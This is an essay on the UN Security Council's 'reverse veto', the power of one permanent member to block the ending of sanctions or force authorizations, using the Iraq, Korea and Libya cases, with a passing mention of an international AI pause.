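# The reverse veto: how one permanent member can keep Security Council sanctions and authorizations in force, and what this means for an AI pause

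## What the reverse veto is and how Security Council measures end

Suppose the United Nations Security Council has imposed sanctions with no expiry date on a country, and fourteen of its fifteen members now vote to lift them. If the fifteenth is one of the five permanent members and votes against, the draft resolution fails and the sanctions stay in force. Every UN member must go on applying them, including the fourteen that voted to lift them.

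In 1993 the American international lawyer David Caron gave the name "reverse veto" to a permanent member's power to block the Security Council from ending or changing an action already under way. An ordinary veto blocks the Council from taking action in the first place. The reverse veto matters because the Council can impose sanctions and authorize war in the name of the whole UN. One power can likewise keep in force any ban that several powers impose together and can lift only together. An international pause on AI development might be such a ban, depending on its terms.

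### The voting rule

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold the Security Council's permanent seats. The UN General Assembly, in which all member states sit, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, five each year. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". One permanent member can therefore block such a decision alone, while it would take seven elected members withholding their votes together to do the same.

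*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) explains that a resolution passes if it has nine votes and no permanent member votes against it, even if one or more of them abstain. This is looser than the literal meaning of "concurring votes", which would require all five to vote yes. Galbraith cites the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia for the point. Permanent members abstained both when the Council imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing of two airliners and when it lifted them. The Council imposed the sanctions in March 1992 by ten votes to none, with China among the five abstainers. It lifted them in September 2003 by thirteen votes to none, and *U.S. Refuses to Lift Sanctions Against Libya* (Kerr) names France and the United States as the two abstainers. The five permanent members therefore don't all have to agree to end a measure, as long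 as none of them votes no.

Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but this rule applies only to decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes and not to coercive measures, as Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) points out. A permanent member with its own grievance against a country under sanctions can therefore still veto an end to them. Britain, France and the United States had all lost citizens in the airliner bombings, and each kept its veto over the end of the Libya sanctions.

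### How measures bind, and how they end

Chapter VII of the UN Charter governs the Council's coercive measures. Before using them, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions under Article 41, such as trade bans, arms embargoes and asset freezes, or turn to military force under Article 42. The Council has no army, so in practice it authorizes willing states to fight. Under Article 25, all 193 UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, so mandatory sanctions bind even the 178 members that had no vote on them. An authorization to use force does not oblige any state to act, but like sanctions, it can outlast the circumstances in which the Council gave it.

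The Charter has no provisions on the repeal, expiry or periodic review of Council measures. In practice, the Council ends a measure by passing a new resolution. Lifting sanctions is a substantive decision, like imposing them, so it also needs nine votes and can be vetoed by any permanent member. States once disagreed about whether a government could stop complying when it judged that a measure had achieved its purpose. Britain, for example, dropped its sanctions on Rhodesia in December 1979, days before the Council did. It is now settled practice that only the Council can end an open-ended measure.

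The Council can avoid the second vote by writing the ending into the original text. It may set a time limit, which Galbraith calls a sunset provision. Her examples include a set of sanctions from 2001 with a one-year limit. Or it may tie the ending to an event. In November 1995, it arranged for certain sanctions to lapse a fixed time after the UN secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. The Council can also suspend a measure, so that it still exists but nobody applies it. The Libya sanctions were suspended for their last four years.

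A September 2026 vote on Iran showed the difference an end date makes. The Council's sanctions on Iran, which had returned a year earlier, are open-ended, but the mandate of the expert panel that monitors them needed renewal. Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend the mandate for a year; the vote was eleven to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the sanctions themselves remained in effect, including the asset freeze and the ban on arms deals. Either veto alone would have stopped the monitoring, but lifting the sanctions takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

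A time limit on a whole sanctions regime gives the advantage to the state that wants the sanctions to end. According to Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, Russia alone blocked the renewal of the sanctions on Mali in August 2023, and they lapsed.

### Three similar terms

A reverse veto is legally the same act as an ordinary veto, a permanent member's negative vote under Article 27(3). A veto always preserves the existing state of affairs, so it prevents a new measure from being adopted but also prevents an existing one from being repealed. A single successful vote to impose sanctions therefore shifts the burden of finding agreement from the states that want sanctions to those that want them lifted.

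The "double veto" differs from the reverse veto in that it widens the range of questions a permanent member can veto. Vetoes do not apply to procedural questions, so members sometimes disagree about whether a question is procedural. At the founding conference, the great powers took the position that this preliminary question was itself open to veto. A permanent member could then vote no twice, first to stop the Council from classing a proposal as procedural and then to defeat the proposal. The Soviet Union did this in 1948 to prevent an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The double veto has no special connection with ending measures.

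A third phrase comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, some Council diplomats described the deal's voting procedure as "reversing the power of the veto". They meant that lifted sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could restore them by vetoing that resolution. Caron's term is more than twenty years older and applies to any measure with no end date, without a special procedure.

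### Caron's argument, and the reply to it

The classic defence of the veto rests on consent. At the 1945 San Francisco conference that drew up the Charter, China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement on voting, which France later supported. They argued that the permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act in so serious a matter "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". The veto also had practical grounds, since enforcement might require the great powers' own forces, and the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had faltered without the United States. Security Council Report describes the veto as a safety valve that lets a permanent member stop a decision in which it will not at least acquiesce.

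Caron objects that this defence justifies starting a measure, but not continuing it once the agreement behind it has gone. Suppose all five permanent members agree on sanctions, and some years later four of them think the target has done enough, or that the sanctions now do more harm than good. The fifth can use the reverse veto to keep the sanctions in force, with the authority of the whole Council behind them. The other four must then carry out a policy they have come to oppose. This is rather close to the predicament that the 1945 statement was meant to spare them, because the great powers obtained the veto so that none of them could be drawn into collective action against its will.

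In support of the 1945 defence, the four did concur once, and each could have insisted on a time limit, since each had a veto over the original text. Its supporters will say that consent to an open-ended measure is consent to it for as long as it lasts, including the rule for ending it. I think this argument works tolerably well against a permanent member that later regrets its vote, but not against anyone else.

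The elected members had no such power over the text, and all of them are replaced within two years. A measure can therefore easily remain in force when none of the current elected members voted for it.

Defenders of the reverse veto have a stronger reply, that a government under sanctions should not escape them by outlasting the Council or dividing it. If sanctions ended as soon as the five permanent members ceased to agree, the target would need to win over only one of them, and it would have a strong incentive to try that instead of complying. This worry is realistic. Graham-Brown (1995), in *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions*, noted that France and Russia, the permanent members most inclined to ease the sanctions on Iraq, both had commercial interests there.

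This is an argument against letting any one permanent member end a measure, but a much weaker one against rules between that and the current veto. If ending a measure required a large majority of the Council and no member had a veto, a target could not escape sanctions by winning over one or two members, and no single member could keep them in force. Caron proposed a rule of this kind, a clause in the original resolution that would let a set number of members end the measure with no veto. The clause had to go into individual resolutions because changing the general rule takes a Charter amendment, which any permanent member can block by refusing to ratify it.

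The reply also assumes that the target has not yet complied, which is often disputed. Graham-Brown quotes Ian Johnstone, who wrote in 1994 that the Iraq sanctions could not change until all five permanent members decided that the resolution's objectives, "as defined by each of them", had been met. On that account, the target must satisfy the strictest of five sets of conditions, and a permanent member can add to its conditions later without asking the other four.

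Galbraith observes that the difficulty of undoing resolutions can also make Council members wary of letting them pass. A permanent member that doubts a proposed measure has a reason to veto it, knowing that it may never be able to end the measure later. It is hard to tell how often this happens, and the reverse veto could instead make a permanent member more willing to pass a measure it strongly wants, because it could control when the measure ends.

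### Why reverse vetoes rarely appear in the voting record

From the UN's founding to the end of 2025, the permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments, by Security Council Report's count. Very little of this record is useful for studying the reverse veto. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's Security Council veto list gives the date, the agenda item and the state that voted no, but not whether the draft would have started or ended a measure. Some absences from the list are still informative. It contains no veto on Iraq between 1991 and 2003, although the permanent members argued over lifting sanctions on the country for much of that time.

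A government that wants sanctions lifted gains little from forcing a vote when it knows a permanent member will veto the draft, so it usually drops the draft or never writes one. Security Council Report calls this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto, and also counts cases where sponsors rewrite a draft to satisfy the state making the threat. Crisis Group gives an example from 2023, when Russia privately threatened to veto the renewal of sanctions on the Somali insurgents Al-Shabaab unless Britain deleted a brief reference to Eritrea. Written records exist only for drafts that members circulate as Council documents, and in most cases they circulate a draft only when they reasonably expect it to pass. Explicit threats therefore tend to be known only through anecdotes, and implicit threats are even harder to establish.

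The reverse veto is hard to study from voting records. The Council may never have voted on ending a measure because a single permanent member was blocking it, or because there were never nine votes for ending it. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as public statements, leaked drafts or journalists' reports.

Such evidence exists for Libya. On 9 September 2003 the Council was due to vote on a British draft to lift the sanctions. Minutes beforehand France threatened a veto, according to Reuters' *French Pressure Holds Up Vote On Lockerbie Sanctions* (2003), and the Council voted fifteen to none to postpone. France wanted more time for talks on compensation. Libya had offered $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, while France had earlier settled for $34 million in total over a French airliner on which 170 people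 died, according to UN News' *Security Council to vote Friday on lifting sanctions against Libya*.

The sanctions were already suspended, so the delay had little effect on Libya's trade. France delayed their formal end, and with it the release of up to $2.7 billion to the families of the Lockerbie victims. Three days later, France abstained and the draft passed. The library's list of vetoes doesn't include the episode, and the last French veto on it is from December 1989.

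## The authorization to use force against Iraq, with Korea and Libya for comparison

Caron drew the idea of the reverse veto from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Security Council demanded that it withdraw and imposed a trade embargo. On 29 November the Council adopted Resolution 678 by twelve votes to two, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining. The resolution authorized the states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for permitting military force, if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991.

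### What Resolution 678 permitted

The Council authorized states to use force for two purposes. The first was to uphold Resolution 660, the original demand for withdrawal, and "all subsequent relevant resolutions". The second was "to restore international peace and security in the area". Anyone could see whether Iraqi troops had left Kuwait, but it is much harder to tell when a region is at peace, and the Council did not say who would decide.

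Resolution 678 had no sunset clause. *Remaining Valid* (Fry 2007) points out that it also gave the UN no way to control or even supervise the fighting once the deadline had passed. The Council asked the states concerned to keep it regularly informed, but no report could end the authorization. The resolution also set no geographic limit. A 1991 UN legal opinion, cited in *By passing the Security Council* (Lobel and Ratner 1999), held that the word "area" in an earlier resolution on Iraq had no geographic definition and took its meaning from the context. Malaysia, which had voted for Resolution 678, complained eight days into the bombing that the coalition was using the resolution as a "blank cheque".

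The word "subsequent" later caused problems because it has two possible meanings. It can mean only the resolutions that the Council passed between 660 and 678 in response to the invasion, or it can mean every later resolution on Iraq, in which case each new Council demand adds to the permitted aims of the war. The narrower meaning fits the debate better. According to Lobel and Ratner, virtually all the members that voted for the resolution described its aim as reversing the aggression against Kuwait.

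### The Soviet plan of February 1991

By late February the coalition had been bombing Iraq for five weeks and was about to begin a ground offensive. The Soviet Union, which had also voted for Resolution 678, tried to arrange an Iraqi withdrawal first. Under the plan it worked out with Iraq's foreign minister on 21 and 22 February, Iraq would leave Kuwait within three weeks of a ceasefire, and the Council's resolutions would then lapse because the reasons for them would no longer exist.

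The United States and the United Kingdom answered that the resolutions could not lapse in this way. Only a new resolution could end the authorization or the sanctions, and either government could veto one. The ground offensive began on 24 February, and Iraq's army was out of Kuwait within days.

On the Soviet view, a measure ends when it has achieved its purpose, so a permanent member would have nothing to veto, whereas the American and British view makes a reverse veto possible because a measure ends when the Council votes to end it. The difficulty with the Soviet view is that somebody must judge whether the purpose has been achieved. Withdrawal would not have met all the demands the Council had made of Iraq by then. For example, Iraq was liable for the damage it had done in Kuwait, and under the Soviet plan the resolution establishing that liability would have lapsed with the rest.

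Caron cautioned that neither government had to cast a veto, and perhaps neither needed to have one, because many other members also wanted Iraq to comply in full before the Council released it. A draft on the Soviet terms might have failed to get nine votes. The two permanent members claimed a reverse veto, but we can't tell from this episode whether it decided the outcome.

### The ceasefire and the theory of revival

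President George H. W. Bush suspended the fighting on 28 February. On 2 March, the Council adopted Resolution 686, which set conditions for a definitive end to hostilities. Iraq had to renounce its annexation of Kuwait, release prisoners and return stolen property, and the authorization to use force would "remain valid" while it did so. In Resolution 687, on 3 April, the Council declared a formal ceasefire, required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under UN inspection, and tied the lifting of sanctions to Iraq's conduct.

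Resolution 687 left unclear whether the ceasefire ended the authorization or only suspended it. In the first paragraph, the Council affirmed all its earlier resolutions on the crisis, including 678, "except as expressly changed below" to achieve the new resolution's goals, "including a formal cease-fire".

The American government took the authorization to be suspended, and set out its reasoning most fully in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authority of the President to Use Military Force Against Iraq*, an opinion of October 2002. The opinion compares the ceasefire to an armistice, which interrupts a war without ending it and which one side may denounce after a serious violation by the other. It also borrows the term "material breach" from treaty law, where it means the violation of a provision essential to an agreement's purpose. Iraq had repeatedly obstructed the weapons inspectors, which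 the opinion treats as a material breach of Resolution 687. On this reasoning, the United States could suspend the ceasefire because it was a party to it, and Resolution 678 would then permit force again without a new Council vote.

There was some precedent for this. In January 1993 the Council's president twice declared Iraq in material breach and warned of serious consequences. American, British and French aircraft then bombed southern Iraq, and the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said the bombing had a mandate from the Council.

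The precedent from December 1998 is much weaker. The United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq for seventy hours without such a declaration. They had asked the Council several times over the previous year to find a material breach, but it had refused, using terms such as "flagrant violation" instead. Lobel and Ratner argue that the Council avoided the phrase deliberately, knowing that Washington and London would use it to justify force. In the debate on the strikes, only Japan supported them, and even the U.S. Department of Justice counts eight members that spoke against them.

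### The case for war in 2003

In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in material breach but gave it "a final opportunity" to disarm. The resolution provided for the Council to meet again if the inspectors reported obstruction, but left open whether the Council would have to vote again before anyone used force. The American ambassador said it contained no "hidden triggers", but added that it would not constrain any state from enforcing earlier resolutions if the Council failed to act. Byers, a scholar of international law, calls the ambiguity intentional and defends it as a way to preserve the rules through a political crisis.

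Early in 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain sought a further resolution. They gave up on 17 March, a week after France said it would vote no. That day the British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, told Parliament that the authority to use force came from the combined effect of Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441. His confidential advice to the prime minister ten days earlier had been more doubtful. It said there was "a reasonable case" for reviving the authority without another vote, but that another resolution was "the safest legal course". He also noted that the American government believed any state could judge for itself whether Iraq was in breach, and that he knew of no other state that agreed. The British view was that the Council had to make this judgment.

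The British and American governments wrote to the Council on 20 March, as the invasion began. In an addendum to Kirgis (2003), *Armed Force in Iraq*, Mary Ellen O'Connell reports that Britain invoked a right to enforce the disarmament resolutions, while the United States argued that the basis of the ceasefire no longer existed and that Resolution 678 applied again. In *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*, the State Department lawyers Taft and Buchwald defended the American position at more length, arguing that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire left member states free to enforce its terms under the 1990 authorization.

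FPRI's *Illegal, Yes; Lawless, Not So Fast* (2003) observed that the failed attempt to get a new resolution weakened this argument politically. It did less damage legally, because a government may ask for support it does not strictly need.

### How the lack of a repeal helped the argument

The revival argument depends on Resolution 678 having remained in force for twelve years. To show that it had, supporters relied on the rule that the United States and the United Kingdom had laid down in February 1991. The U.S. Department of Justice stressed in a legal opinion that the resolution had no time limit, unlike the Council's authorizations for Somalia, Rwanda and Bosnia. John Yoo, who was a deputy in the office that wrote the opinion, reasoned the same way in *International Law and the War in Iraq*. Fry quotes his claim that the Council ends an authorization either by expressly terminating it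 or by setting a time limit at the start. Because Resolution 678 had no time limit, only express termination was left, and the United States or the United Kingdom could veto that.

On this reasoning, the Council's failure to repeal the authorization is evidence that the authorization continued, even though its opponents could not repeal it. Eight members spoke against the 1998 strikes, one short of the nine votes needed for a resolution, and with a ninth they would still have faced two vetoes. Fry, who thinks the invasion was lawful, says the Council should pass a resolution ending a perpetual authorization if it causes instability, but this advice is of little use when the states relying on the authorization can veto its repeal.

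Timing also weakens the comparison with Somalia, Rwanda and Bosnia, since all three authorizations came after 1990. The Council began to set limits partly in response to its experience with Iraq, so those limits are weak evidence of what it meant when it adopted Resolution 678. The Council had authorized force only twice before then, for Korea and for a naval blockade connected with Rhodesia. According to Fry, Murphy (2004) points out in *Assessing the Legality of Invading Iraq* that neither authorization had a time limit or an express termination, yet both ended.

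### Whether the revival argument succeeds

Even if only a new resolution could end the authorization, the Council adopted one, Resolution 687, and the United States and the United Kingdom both voted for it. The question is therefore what the Council did in that resolution, and Lobel and Ratner have the stronger argument on this.

They first point out that the Council affirmed in Resolution 686 that its earlier resolutions "continue to have full force and effect", but left this phrase out of Resolution 687 a month later. The formal ceasefire also took effect when Iraq accepted its terms, before Iraq had carried them out. India and China had abstained on Resolution 686 because it continued the authorization to use force, but both voted for Resolution 687.

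The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The first American draft of Resolution 687 would have let coalition states use "all necessary means" to guarantee the border between Iraq and Kuwait, but the Council rejected this as going too far. According to India, the sponsors had explained that the Council itself would meet to respond to any violation of the border. It would be strange if members had refused to let individual states use force to protect the border, which was at the centre of the war, but had implicitly let them use it to enforce weapons inspections.

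Supporters of the argument reply that the Council reaffirmed Resolution 678 and said it was changing earlier resolutions only where it did so "expressly". It never expressly cancelled the authorization. Fry bases this point instead on the promise that the authorization would "remain valid" until Iraq met the conditions of Resolution 686. He argues that Iraq never met them and that no later resolution expressly removed the promise. This is the most careful textual case for the invasion, but neither government relied on it in 2003, which Fry finds mysterious. One difficulty is that those conditions concerned matters such as prisoners and property, not inspections, so the governments would have had to justify a war over weapons by citing Iraq's unfinished obligations to Kuwait.

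The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a single state can decide that the ceasefire is over. Even if Resolution 678 survived in suspended form, a state that wants to revive it must still establish this. The American government answered that a material breach is an objective fact, which any party may establish. But even if a breach is an objective fact, it doesn't follow that every state has the right to act on its own view of it. The Council had itself found material breaches in the early 1990s, had refused to do so in 1997 and 1998, and in Resolution 1441 had arranged to meet again before anything further happened. If only the Council could revive the suspended authorization, Resolution 678 would not have permitted the invasion.

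The revival argument therefore probably fails, though Resolution 687 is worded loosely enough that competent lawyers defended it. The Council could not settle the matter by voting, because the United States or the United Kingdom would have vetoed a draft declaring that Resolution 678 no longer authorized force, and France had promised to veto a new authorization. A permanent member can thus use its veto to preserve a doubtful interpretation of an old resolution as well as the resolution itself.

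Lobel and Ratner propose changing the default so that a permanent ceasefire ends an authorization unless the Council explicitly extends it. They compare Resolution 678 with the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 over Korea. The emergency stayed in force for more than 25 years, and presidents used its powers for purposes unrelated to the war. Under their rule, a government that wanted to resume fighting would need a new vote, which any permanent member could block. *Inspections and Their Enforcement* (2002) argued that armed enforcement of inspections in Iraq could not rest solely on a later resolution open to veto. An inspected state may not take the threat of force very seriously if one friendly permanent member can block it.

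### Korea: a command that the Council does not control

The Council's resolutions on Korea are the oldest test of how long an open-ended authorization lasts. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over China's seat. Two days later, in Resolution 83, the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack and "restore international peace and security in the area", words it used again for Iraq forty years later. The vote was seven to one, with Yugoslavia against and Egypt and India not taking part. On 7 July, in Resolution 84, the Council recommended that states place their forces under a unified command led by the United States, with seven members in favor and three abstaining. Neither resolution had an end date.

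The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August, after both resolutions had passed, and could now veto any new ones. When the United States wanted approval that autumn to carry the war into North Korea, it went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

An armistice stopped the fighting in July 1953, and the Council has never repealed the two resolutions. If the revival argument were right, the states that fought under the unified command could still attack North Korea whenever it seriously violated the armistice, as it often has. Lobel and Ratner thought that nobody would seriously claim this. Fry largely agrees that such authorizations probably lapse over time, but makes an exception for Iraq because of the words "remain valid" in Resolution 686. Policy Options also notes that the Council expressly adopted Resolution 678 under Chapter VII, but not the Korean resolutions. This difference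 concerns how much authority the Council was using in 1950 and has little bearing on how long that authority lasted.

The unified command, now called the United Nations Command, still exists and is led by an American general. In November 1975 the General Assembly passed two rival resolutions that both looked forward to its dissolution. One made this conditional on new arrangements to preserve the armistice, and the other also called for the withdrawal of all foreign troops serving under the UN flag. Neither resolution bound the United States. In 1994 Boutros-Ghali told North Korea's foreign minister that the Council had only recommended the command and had never controlled it, so the decision to dissolve it belonged to the American government, not to any UN body. On this view the United States does not need a reverse veto to keep the command, because the Council cannot vote to dissolve it.

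### Libya in 2011

The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi. It authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, imposed a no-fly zone and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The Council said it was ready to review the measures at any time, but it set no expiry date for them.

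NATO's air campaign soon reached well beyond the front lines and helped the rebels advance on the capital. Russia and China, which had abstained on the resolution, and South Africa, which had voted for it, were among the states that accused NATO of using a mandate to protect civilians in order to overthrow the government. They could not withdraw the mandate, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States were all taking part in the campaign and any of them could have vetoed a repeal. The critics probably also lacked the nine votes needed to pass one, since the five abstainers and South Africa made only six. In March, either Russia or China could have insisted on an expiry date by threatening a veto, but both let the resolution pass without one.

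Russia and China were less accommodating over Syria. On 4 October 2011, while the Libyan authorization was still in force, they vetoed a draft resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. The draft did not authorize force, but the Russian ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from "the Libyan experience". This fits Galbraith's observation that members grow wary of passing resolutions they may be unable to undo. The evidence is imperfect, because Russia also had other reasons to protect the Syrian government, its ally.

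Rebel fighters killed Gaddafi on 20 October. A week later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2016, which ended both the authorization and the no-fly zone at 11:59 p.m. on 31 October. Libya's interim leader had asked NATO to stay until the end of the year, but NATO had already made a preliminary decision to finish on 31 October. The Council therefore ended the mandate on the date chosen by the states using it.

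## The Iraq sanctions, 1990 to 2003: the terms for lifting them and who blocked it

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion of Kuwait, and kept most of them in force until May 2003. Thirteen members voted for them, while Cuba and Yemen abstained. Their aim, stated in paragraph 2 of *Security Council resolution 661 (1990)*, was to make Iraq withdraw and to restore the authority of Kuwait's government. All states had to stop buying Iraqi goods, selling goods to Iraq and sending it money, with exceptions for medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. The Council set up a committee of all fifteen of its members to oversee the embargo. It set no end date and no procedure for lifting the sanctions.

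By March 1991 Iraq had left Kuwait and the Kuwaiti government was returning. The Council then lifted the embargo on Kuwait, which it had imposed during the occupation so that Iraq could not profit from Kuwaiti oil. It kept the embargo on Iraq, and on 3 April it adopted Resolution 687, which gave that embargo new aims. Twelve members voted for the resolution, including all five permanent ones. Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

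### What Resolution 687 required

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* divided the embargo into a ban on selling to Iraq, a ban on buying from it and a ban on supplying it with arms, and set different terms for ending each. Under paragraph 20, food could enter Iraq once the seller's government had notified the sanctions committee. Other essential civilian goods could enter if no committee member objected, so any one of the fifteen members could hold up a shipment. All other sales remained illegal.

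In paragraph 21 the Council undertook to review the ban on sales every sixty days and decide whether to reduce or lift it, taking account of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". These included how far Iraq had carried out "all relevant resolutions" but were not limited to that, so a member could cite missing Kuwaiti prisoners, stolen Kuwaiti archives or the treatment of Iraq's Kurds as grounds for keeping the ban.

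The reviews gave Iraq little protection. Members met in private, and the ban continued unless they agreed to change it. Until 1997, the Council's president reported after each review that members had not agreed that the conditions for a change existed. Under a sunset clause, the same disagreement would have ended the ban.

Paragraph 22 was more important to Iraq because it governed exports, and Iraq earned nearly all its foreign income from oil. It also contained a much more definite promise. The ban on Iraqi exports would "have no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a programme for compensating the victims of the invasion and there was "Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions" in paragraphs 8 to 13. The Council approved the compensation programme within months. In paragraphs 8 to 13, the Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons,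 its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme, and to accept long-term monitoring. Kuwaiti prisoners and property are covered in paragraphs 15 and 30, so they had no bearing on the export ban.

The words "upon Council agreement" made this promise subject to the veto, because deciding that a country has disarmed is a substantive matter, not a procedural one. The weapons inspectors could only advise the Council. The Council could instead have tied the end of the ban to a report by the inspectors, much as it later tied some Balkan sanctions to a report on the Dayton accords.

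Several members argued that the Council was nonetheless bound to agree once Iraq had done what was required. At the UN Security Council's *4084th Meeting* (1999), the Russian ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said that under the Council's earlier decisions, completing the disarmament tasks would entail the final lifting of sanctions. China's ambassador said the Council had an obligation to carry out its resolutions "honourably". This is a fair reading of paragraph 22, but a permanent member could still veto the Council's agreement.

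The International Court of Justice had considered a similar problem with the admission of new UN members. In 1948 it advised that a state voting on an application may not add conditions to those in the Charter. In 1950 it advised that the General Assembly could not admit an applicant without the Council's recommendation, even if only a veto had blocked that recommendation. By the same reasoning, a permanent member that refused for an improper reason to recognize Iraq's disarmament would have acted wrongly, but the ban would have stayed in force.

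The arms embargo came with the weakest commitment to end it. Under paragraph 24, it would last until the Council "takes a further decision". In paragraph 28, the Council agreed to review it regularly, considering Iraq's compliance and "general progress towards the control of armaments in the region". Iraq could have met every demand and still remained under embargo because its neighbours kept their weapons. The Council excluded chemical, biological and nuclear items from these reviews.

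### The demand that Saddam Hussein must go

Resolution 687 does not require Iraq to change its leader, but within weeks the American and British governments said they would keep the sanctions for as long as Saddam Hussein was president. John Major, the British prime minister, told a party conference in Perth on 10 May 1991 that Britain would veto any attempt at the UN to weaken them "for so long as Saddam Hussein remains in power". Pienaar and Doyle (1991), in *UK Maintains Tough Line on*, reported little surprise at the UN, where many had long felt that the coalition was changing its conditions.

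Robert Gates, whom President Bush had just nominated to head the CIA, set out the same American position in detail that month, according to the oil newsletter MEES (*US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions*, 1991). On 20 May, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Iraq Sanctions*, Secretary of State James Baker said the administration was "not interested in seeing a relaxation of sanctions" while Hussein ruled. Baker testified to Congress a few days later, and Fletcher and Theodoulou (*Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long*, 1991) observed that his testimony went beyond the terms of the ceasefire resolution.

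The Council had changed the purpose of the sanctions in April, but it did so openly, in a resolution that any permanent member could have vetoed. The United States and Britain never put their new condition to a vote, and they did not need to, because they could enforce it by vetoing any resolution to lift the sanctions.

The condition departed further from the resolution when applied to the export ban than to the ban on sales. A government could argue, though not easily, that Hussein's "policies and practices" would never improve, and so oppose any change to the ban on sales under paragraph 21. That argument did not work for the export ban, because paragraph 22 concerned weapons, which Hussein could give up.

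It is also uncertain how seriously the Bush administration pursued Hussein's removal. The study *hope not a policy* describes regime change as a vague hope throughout the crisis. On that account, the policy was to contain Iraq until Hussein or a successor fully complied with the UN's demands, so Hussein himself could have ended the containment by complying. But Iraq's government had to go by what Baker and Major had said in public.

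The American position then shifted several times. On 13 January 1993, a week before taking office, Bill Clinton said Hussein had only to "change his behavior" to have a different relationship with the United States and the UN. The next day Clinton said this policy was no different from Bush's. In March 1993 the new administration and the British government softened the demand, indicating that sanctions could end with Hussein still in power if Iraq carried out all the Council's resolutions. In January 1995 Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, said the United States would oppose any modification until Iraq had moved to comply with "all its outstanding obligations", as the Institute for Public Accuracy records. The United States was no longer demanding a new leader, but it still asked for more than the disarmament that paragraph 22 required.

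By 1997 the United States had returned to its harder line. In a speech at Georgetown University that March, Albright, now secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. She said that Iraq also had to prove its peaceful intentions, and that the evidence was overwhelming that Hussein's intentions would never be peaceful. In November, after Iraq expelled American inspectors, Clinton said the sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he [Hussein] lasts". In October 1998 Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support removing Hussein.

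### The case that Iraq had not complied

The United States and Britain had a second reason for refusing, that Iraq had lied about its weapons, and this one did rest on the resolution. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme, and it maintained this until July 1995, when it admitted having produced biological agents. In August Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads, and handed over crates of documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm.

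Iraq also denied at first that it had produced the nerve agent VX. It later admitted to several tonnes, but always denied putting it into weapons. In June 1998 an American army laboratory reported traces of VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads. Iraq disputed the result, and later tests in France and Switzerland were less clear. At the Security Council's meeting in December 1999, the American delegate cited the biological and VX programmes as two of the inspectors' main discoveries, and added that no Council member claimed Iraq had disarmed as required. No other speaker directly contradicted this, though Lavrov said that Iraq no longer threatened anyone and that the Council had for years seen no concrete proof of a threat.

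Iraq had also done much of what the Council asked. *End U.N. Sanctions Against Iraq*, an August 1999 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, noted that Iraq had accepted permanent monitoring in November 1993 and recognized Kuwait and the new border. The inspectors had eliminated much of Iraq's nuclear, missile and chemical capability, most of it in the first half of the decade and with very little Iraqi help. The article conceded that the inspectors had good reason to doubt Iraq on biological weapons. Gabon's ambassador told the Council that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which ran the nuclear inspections, had found no sign that Iraq still had nuclear weapons or any practical ability to make them. Questions about its chemical and biological weapons were still open.

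After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no sign of an active biological weapons programme after 1996, when UN inspectors demolished the main production plant. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the weapons without inspectors present, which breached Resolution 687, and it then could not prove that they were gone.

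Until 1995 Iraq clearly had not met the condition in paragraph 22, and even an impartial Council should have refused to lift the export ban, so the demand for Hussein's removal made no practical difference. From about 1996 Iraq may in fact have met most of the condition, but the Council had no way to know this and, given Iraq's record, little reason to take its word. The United States and Britain therefore never had to say what they would do if the inspectors certified that Iraq had disarmed. Albright's 1997 speech suggests that the United States would still have refused to lift the ban.

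### The split after 1998

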